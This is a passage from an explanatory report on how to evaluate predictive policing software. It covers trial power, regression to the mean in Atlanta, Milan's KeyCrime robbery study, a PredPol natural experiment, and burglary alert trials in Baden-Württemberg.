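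The draw could have produced 1,024 different groups of marked-car districts, one from each block of four. Researchers could compute the difference in crime for every possible group and see how unusual the actual difference is. *Policing Predicted Crime Areas* (Ratcliffe and Taylor, 2025) reports that the daily counts have been in a public archive since February 2025, although researchers need approval to use them.

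### Designs that would help

The researchers' model adjusted for the number of cells in the treatment areas but not for how much crime each district had before the trial. If past crime explained three quarters of the difference between districts, adjusting for it would raise the power to detect a 31% reduction from about 12% to about 25%. This would not require a larger trial, but 25% power is still too low to detect such a reduction reliably.

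Randomising days within each district, as with the two kinds of map in Los Angeles, lets each district serve as its own control, so differences between districts don't affect the comparison. If all 20 districts had used a marked car on a random half of the 90 days, the other half would have had about 136 property crimes in the forecast areas, just under the 138 needed to detect a 31% reduction. The force would have needed ten cars a day, as in the real trial, but could have tested only one tactic.

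As in Los Angeles, the weakness is that any deterrence carrying over into a day without a marked car makes the trial underestimate the effect. Switching conditions weekly, as in Pittsburgh, reduces the problem.

In Philadelphia, expanding the area studied from three cells to about 20 raised the number of control crimes from 15 to 68. But the estimated reduction in crime fell from 60% to 31%, which raised the number of crimes needed to detect it from 31 to 138. At both sizes, the trial had about half the crimes it needed. Larger areas help only if the effect of a patrol car fades more slowly with distance than it did here. They also bring more residents under extra policing, most of them on blocks with little crime, and Taylor and Ratcliffe want researchers to weigh that against the gain in statistical power.

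**Pooling cities.** Taylor and Ratcliffe doubt that this is worth the trouble. Running a randomised trial with one police department is hard enough, and in their calculation even 46 districts gave a power of only 32%. That calculation randomises whole districts, however. If several cities randomised days, each would contribute a full comparison of its own:

| Design | Time to detect a 31% reduction | Time to detect an 11% reduction |
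|---|---|---|
| Five districts per condition, no adjustment for past crime | Not possible at any length | Not possible at any length |
| Random days in 20 districts | 3 months | 2.2 years |
| Random days in five cities of 20 districts each | Under 3 weeks | 5 to 6 months |

The times are calculated as if crimes occurred independently and each city had as much crime as Philadelphia's control districts, so real trials would take somewhat longer.

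Researchers can also get more units by randomising smaller places. In *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (2017), Blattman, Green and colleagues randomly assigned 1,919 streets in Bogotá. The drawback is that crime can move between neighbouring streets with different treatments.

Calls to the police are much more frequent than recorded burglaries, and Taylor and Ratcliffe think this partly explains why trials of hotspot patrol more often find significant effects. They advise against counting calls instead, because the public wants police to reduce serious crime. They suggest that researchers simulate a planned trial on the department's past records before it starts, to see whether it has any chance of success.

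None of these designs would make it practical to compare a forecast with a hotspot map by counting crime. Suppose patrols deter 31% of the crime in the areas they cover, and those areas contain 14% of the city's property crime when chosen with a hotspot map and 17% when chosen with a forecast. The city's property crime during the shift would then fall by 4.3% with the hotspot map and 5.3% with the forecast. If all 20 districts used the two maps on random days, detecting that difference would take more than 40 years.

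Answering the two questions separately is much quicker. A silent test could detect the difference between 14% and 17% using under four months of the city's daytime property crime, and a trial that assigns patrols to random days could measure the share of crime a marked car prevents in the places it patrols. Multiplying that difference by the share prevented gives an estimate of what the forecast adds, as long as patrols deter the same share of crime in the cells that only the forecast picks. A force could check that assumption only roughly, because those cells are few and have little crime.

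## Studies of deployed systems without random assignment

Most police forces that bought forecasting software never ran a trial of it. They switched it on, often in the districts that worried them most, and then looked at the crime figures. To judge the software afterwards, evaluators have to estimate what those figures would have been without it. There are four common ways to do this:

| Method | Source of the counterfactual | Assumption |
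|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | The same place in an earlier period | Crime would have stayed level |
| Difference-in-differences | The earlier level, plus the change in places without the software | Both groups would have changed by the same amount |
| Synthetic control | A weighted mix of other places that matched the treated one beforehand | The mix would have gone on matching it |
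| Natural experiment | Similar places that a quirk of the rules left out | The quirk had nothing to do with crime |

At best, each method estimates the effect of switching the software on. Explaining why it worked or failed also requires logs of where officers went. Without them, an evaluator who finds no change in crime can't tell a useless forecast from one that nobody followed, as in Plainfield. If crime fell, the evaluator can't be sure that any officer was in the predicted areas to cause it.

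### Atlanta and regression to the mean

From July 2013, Atlanta's police used PredPol for 90 days in two of the city's six zones. Police Chief Magazine's *Predictive Policing in Action in Atlanta, Georgia* reports that total crime fell by 8% and 9% in those two zones compared with the previous 90 days, and rose by 1% to 8% in the other four. PredPol's account, in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* (2014), gives falls of 7% and 9%, rises of 4% to 9% in three other zones, and no change in the fourth. The city extended the software to every zone in November 2013. The police stopped using it in 2016, according to their reply to a public records request in MuckRock's *Predictive policing software*.

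Comparison with the other four zones helps rule out causes that affected the whole city, such as the summer weather, but not regression to the mean. If police pick a place because its latest crime figure was unusually high, the next figure will usually be lower whatever they do.

Suppose a city has six zones with the same underlying average of 1,000 crimes a quarter. Chance, weather and a few frequent offenders move each zone's figure up or down by about 8% (one standard deviation). The table shows a typical spread of figures for one spring. The police then install software in the two zones with the highest figures, and it has no effect.

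| Zone | Spring | Expected in summer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (software) | 1,101 | 1,000 | −9% |
| B (software) | 1,051 | 1,000 | −5% |
| C | 1,016 | 1,000 | −2% |
| D | 984 | 1,000 | +2% |
| E | 949 | 1,000 | +5% |
| F | 899 | 1,000 | +11% |

Crime falls by 7% in the zones with software and rises by 4% in the others, much as it did in Atlanta. A difference-in-differences calculation would give an estimated reduction of 11 percentage points, even though the software did nothing. The software in Atlanta may have reduced crime. But if the police chose the two zones because crime there had recently been high, which would be a natural way to choose, the figures can't show that it did.

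Figures for small places vary much more. If 1,000 boxes each average two burglaries a quarter, about 53 of them will have five or more in any given quarter by chance alone, with an average of 5.4. In the next quarter, those 53 boxes will average two again, a fall of 63% with no change in policing. *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, a case study from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), says that La Plata, in Argentina, reported a 40% fall in crime in the hotspots it had identified, but notes that there was no evaluation. It also lists a Dutch trial of CAS in which over 30% of thefts happened in the predicted zones, which measures recall rather than crime prevented.

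*Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) describes how Santa Cruz began testing PredPol in 2011 after an unprecedented crime wave, so crime was likely to fall anyway. It also cites a test in Greater Manchester, where burglary fell by 26% in one ward and 9% across the city. PredPol (2013) advertised a 6% fall in street violence after three months in North Kent. In the invented city above, a zone's figure often changes by that much from one quarter to the next.

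### Solving robberies in Milan

Mastrobuoni's own study has a much better design, but it concerns a different kind of tool. Mario Venturi, a Milan police officer, wrote KeyCrime to deal with robberies of banks, pharmacies and other businesses. Officers use it to link robberies by the same people, based on camera footage and interviews with victims. It then predicts where and when each group will strike next and what sort of business it will target, rather than scoring grid cells.

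Milan has two police forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri. At any time, the Polizia covers two of the city's three sectors and the Carabinieri covers the third. The forces rotate about every six hours, so which one handles a robbery is close to random. Only the Polizia had KeyCrime from January 2008 until 2010, when prosecutors made it share its reports.

KeyCrime can't predict a group's first robbery because it has no data on the group yet. First robberies therefore show how the police forces compare without the software. Mastrobuoni counted a robbery as solved if police made an arrest before the same group committed another. The counts below are calculated from his percentages.

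| Robberies solved, 2008–2009 | A group's first robbery | Its later robberies |
|---|---|---|
| Polizia | 14.8% (62 of 420) | 15.0% (77 of 513) |
| Carabinieri | 13.0% (21 of 161) | 5.6% (9 of 161) |

The Carabinieri solved a much smaller share of later robberies than of first ones, perhaps because the most inept robbers get caught at once. The Polizia solved the same share of both. The difference-in-differences is nearly 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 16. Attributing it to KeyCrime requires assuming that, without the software, the Polizia's rate would have dropped as much as the Carabinieri's did.

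Two other comparisons make this more believable. The Polizia waits a day before interviewing victims, so when a group commits two robberies on the same day, patrols have no updated prediction for the second. The Polizia solved under 5% of these second robberies but over 15% of those that came a day later, while the Carabinieri's rate did not rise. The gap between the forces also nearly closed once the Carabinieri received the reports. A general difference in skill would not explain either pattern. The Polizia collected all the data, including the links between robberies, which is a weakness, but Mastrobuoni's comparisons by day and by year depend less on those links.

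The robbers were unusually predictable. About 70% of a group's later robberies hit the type of business it had most often robbed before, and 34% fell in its usual neighbourhood, a square three kilometres wide. Nearly 60% happened within a week of the group's previous robbery. Patrols could wait near a likely target and know whom to look for, which they could not do with only a box on a PredPol map.

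Mastrobuoni measured how many robberies police solved and used that to estimate how many were prevented. If police solve a share *c* of a group's robberies, the group commits about 1/*c* of them before an arrest. That is 17.8 robberies when police solve 5.6%, and 6.4 when KeyCrime raises the share by ten percentage points. With about 85 repeat groups a year, he estimates 935 fewer robberies and €2.5 million less stolen, for a staff cost of under €100,000 a year.

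The 5.6% comes from only nine solved robberies, however, so the true rate could easily be from 3% to 10%, which would put the first figure between 10 and 34 robberies per group. Milan also recorded only about 620 business robberies a year during the study, so preventing 935 means there would have been two and a half times as many without KeyCrime, which seems like a lot.

### Milan's missing twin

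Mastrobuoni checked this against bank robberies, for which the Italian Banking Association keeps its own figures. Milan's monthly rate fell from about 1.4 per 100,000 residents to 0.5 between 2008 and 2011, after years of increases. He wanted to compare Milan's rate with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other large Italian cities that had followed the same path until 2008.

No weighted average of other places could match Milan, because bank robbery had risen faster there than anywhere else, and an ordinary average can't rise faster than all its parts. Mastrobuoni therefore allowed negative weights and gave Milan its own time trend. With this method, he estimated that KeyCrime lowered the rate by about 1.5 per 100,000, which is more than the initial rate. This implies that without KeyCrime the rate would have kept climbing, to around 2 per 100,000, but it might instead have fallen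 back through regression to the mean.

Mastrobuoni acknowledges that a fall in crime alone would not be a powerful test. He notes that theft, shoplifting and violent crime in the province had also been rising and did not start falling in 2008, which counts against a general fall in crime as the explanation. But robberies of all businesses in the province fell only from 38 per 100,000 to about 28, well short of the fall the 1/*c* formula implies, although KeyCrime covered only the city.

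VICE News' *The Milan police have a high-tech solution to catch robbers* reports that robberies fell by 51% and the share of solved cases rose to 60%, but in Mastrobuoni's data the overall share is 14%. The gap may come from how a solved case is defined, since 56% of the robberies in his data belonged to a series in which police eventually arrested someone.

### PredPol boxes that officers stopped receiving

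*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) uses a change in PredPol's settings as a natural experiment. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction with over a million people, where officers on the day shift received 24 boxes per district. Until 20 November 2019, the software chose the boxes using assault, robbery, car theft, theft from cars and reports of gunshots. The department then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the list of boxes. PredPol kept computing the old list, but nobody received it.

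Jabri could therefore compare boxes on the old list while officers received it with boxes on that list after they stopped receiving it. The analysis adjusts for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crime, the trend in its district and whether the new list included it. The main advantage over a before-and-after comparison is that regression to the mean should affect both periods about equally, since the same formula picked the boxes in each.

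The design still requires that the change was unrelated to crime in those boxes. The official in charge of PredPol told Jabri that the change was random, but a department might well add burglary to its forecasts because burglary was becoming a problem. The boxes that dropped off the list also probably ranked low on it, and if the adjustments don't fully account for that, the study understates the effect of patrols.

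| Per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in flagged boxes | Estimated effect of delivering the box | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to 0.0 |
| The same, including the eight boxes around it | 25.3 | −4.8 | −9.2 to −0.4 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 |

Serious crime was about 31% lower in the boxes that officers received, with no sign that it moved to adjacent areas. This is one fewer crime for every 340 boxes, or about one per district every two weeks. But the interval runs from almost no reduction to a 62% reduction.

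The department did not record where its cars were, so Jabri estimated the effect of delivering a box whether or not officers visited it (an intention-to-treat effect). If officers skipped half of the boxes, crime in the ones they visited would have had to fall by about 62% to produce this result. In Los Angeles, where the police did have location data, most visits lasted under a minute.

Jabri cites a rise in calls about gunshots, of 0.58 per 1,000 boxes, as evidence that officers did go to the flagged boxes. But flagged boxes averaged only 0.49 such calls, so at face value almost none would have come in without patrols. That is hard to believe, and a patrol log would have been much better evidence.

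Jabri also tried a regression discontinuity, which compares boxes that barely made the list with boxes that barely missed it. The comparison needs the software's risk scores, which PredPol did not provide, so Jabri trained a neural network to reconstruct them. The network classified 92% of boxes correctly, and the method requires dropping the rest, which were probably closest to the cutoff and so the most useful here. The estimate, a 64% reduction in crime, is less trustworthy than the main result.

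The results on arrests are more worrying because when officers received a box, arrests of white people for serious violence fell there, while arrests of Black people did not. The difference was statistically significant when Jabri included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.02) but not in the boxes alone (p = 0.09). Traffic arrests of Black people also seemed to rise, which matters because officers have more discretion over traffic stops than over robberies.

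### Burglary alerts in Baden-Württemberg

The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested the program PRECOBS twice, first without random assignment and then with it. PRECOBS identifies burglaries that are likely to lead to another one nearby. If a police operator agrees with the assessment, patrols get a seven-day alert for a circle with a radius of 500 metres.

During the first pilot, in the winter of 2015–16, burglary fell in Stuttgart, as it had the winter before, but rose by 58% in the city of Karlsruhe. A before-and-after comparison would have made the software look good in Stuttgart and bad in Karlsruhe. Between the first pilot and the second, two winters later, burglary fell by 20% in the Stuttgart police area and 45% in the Karlsruhe police area. The software can't explain that drop, because it was running in both winters. Gerstner and Dohse (2023) point out in *Predictive Policing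 als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* that burglary was falling throughout Germany, from 167,136 cases in 2015 to 116,540 in 2017.

They consider it a sign of success that repeat burglaries made up a smaller share of cases in the software's target areas than in earlier years. But the software's developers had drawn those areas around places where repeat burglaries used to be common, so regression to the mean would make the share fall there even if the software had no effect.

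In the second pilot, each accepted alert was randomly either sent to patrols or withheld from them. Gerstner and Dohse then counted further burglaries within each alert's circle over the seven days.

| Alerts with no further burglary | Sent to patrols | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts | 82% | 67% |
| Alerts that operators added near the target areas | 73% | 84% |

Patrols seemed to help after automatic alerts and to do harm after alerts from operators, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across all 169 alerts, those that went out were followed by about 30% fewer further burglaries than those that did not, with an interval from 65% fewer to 40% more.

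The effect, a reduction of about 57%, became significant only when Gerstner and Dohse adjusted for the distance to the nearest motorway or trunk road. The adjustment is legitimate because alerts don't affect that distance, and burglaries near fast roads were more likely to be followed by another. But they tried various models on a small sample, and a result that depends on one added variable is fragile. They call the effect moderate and urge caution.

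The experiment's satellite data on police cars show why patrol logs matter even in an experiment. Patrol time in the circle roughly doubled after an alert went out. Police go to the scene of a burglary anyway, so patrol time also rose by about 30% to 75% after alerts that were kept secret and after burglaries with no alert. The experiment therefore compared a larger increase in patrol with a smaller one.

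Gerstner and Dohse estimate that, after adjustment, each alert prevented 0.29 burglaries. Stuttgart's officers spent an average of 79 hours on each alert, which would be about 270 hours per burglary prevented. Ratcliffe's estimate for marked cars in Philadelphia is of the same order of magnitude, at 240 car-hours per crime prevented.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago police used a list of people forecast to be at risk of gun violence, but RAND found that the first version did not reduce gun violence, according to the R Street Institute. People on the list were more likely to be arrested than similar people but no less likely to be shot. Officers had little guidance on what to do with the names, so even a correct forecast would not have protected anyone. Programmes that warn high-risk people and offer them social services have a much better record. By 2016 more than 280,000 residents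 had a score high enough to attract police attention, far too many to help in that way.

### Comparison with the randomised trials

Jabri's main finding, like that of the randomised hotspot patrol trials, is that patrols reduced crime in the targeted places without displacing it to nearby areas. The size of the reduction is harder to reconcile, because Jabri's estimate is nearly three times the trials' 11% average, even though the trials usually used more police time than a PredPol box received.

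The study's low precision may explain much of this. With a standard error of 1.5 crimes per 1,000 boxes, only an estimate of at least 2.9 could be statistically significant. If the true effect was an 11% reduction, or about 1.0 crimes per 1,000 boxes, a significant estimate would have to be almost three times too large. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that patrols in the boxes reduced crime, but it is poor evidence of the size of the reduction.

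Brantingham and colleagues found no detectable change in the ethnic mix of arrests in Los Angeles, but their experiment varied only the method of choosing boxes. Jabri compared boxes that officers were told to patrol with boxes that they weren't. The two studies' findings on race could both be right, although they seem to conflict, if extra patrol itself changes who gets arrested, however the boxes are chosen.

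Milan's results differ most clearly from those of the trials. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which officers came across a predicted crime in progress, whereas Milan's police, using KeyCrime, made more than half of their robbery arrests during the robbery or the escape. That success probably doesn't carry over to burglary or car theft, where the police seldom have a description of the offender and can't tell which crimes the same person committed.

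Neither Jabri nor the German evaluators compared the software with a good map of past crime, and Mastrobuoni's comparison force patrolled in a traditional, more random way. The Atlanta pilot, though the weakest study, came closest to that comparison. Atlanta's police had relied on hotspot maps before the pilot, so if the other four zones kept using them, the pilot compared forecasts with hotspot maps. Choosing the two pilot zones at random would have dealt with regression to the mean, but 90 days in six zones would still have provided too little data to detect a realistic gain.
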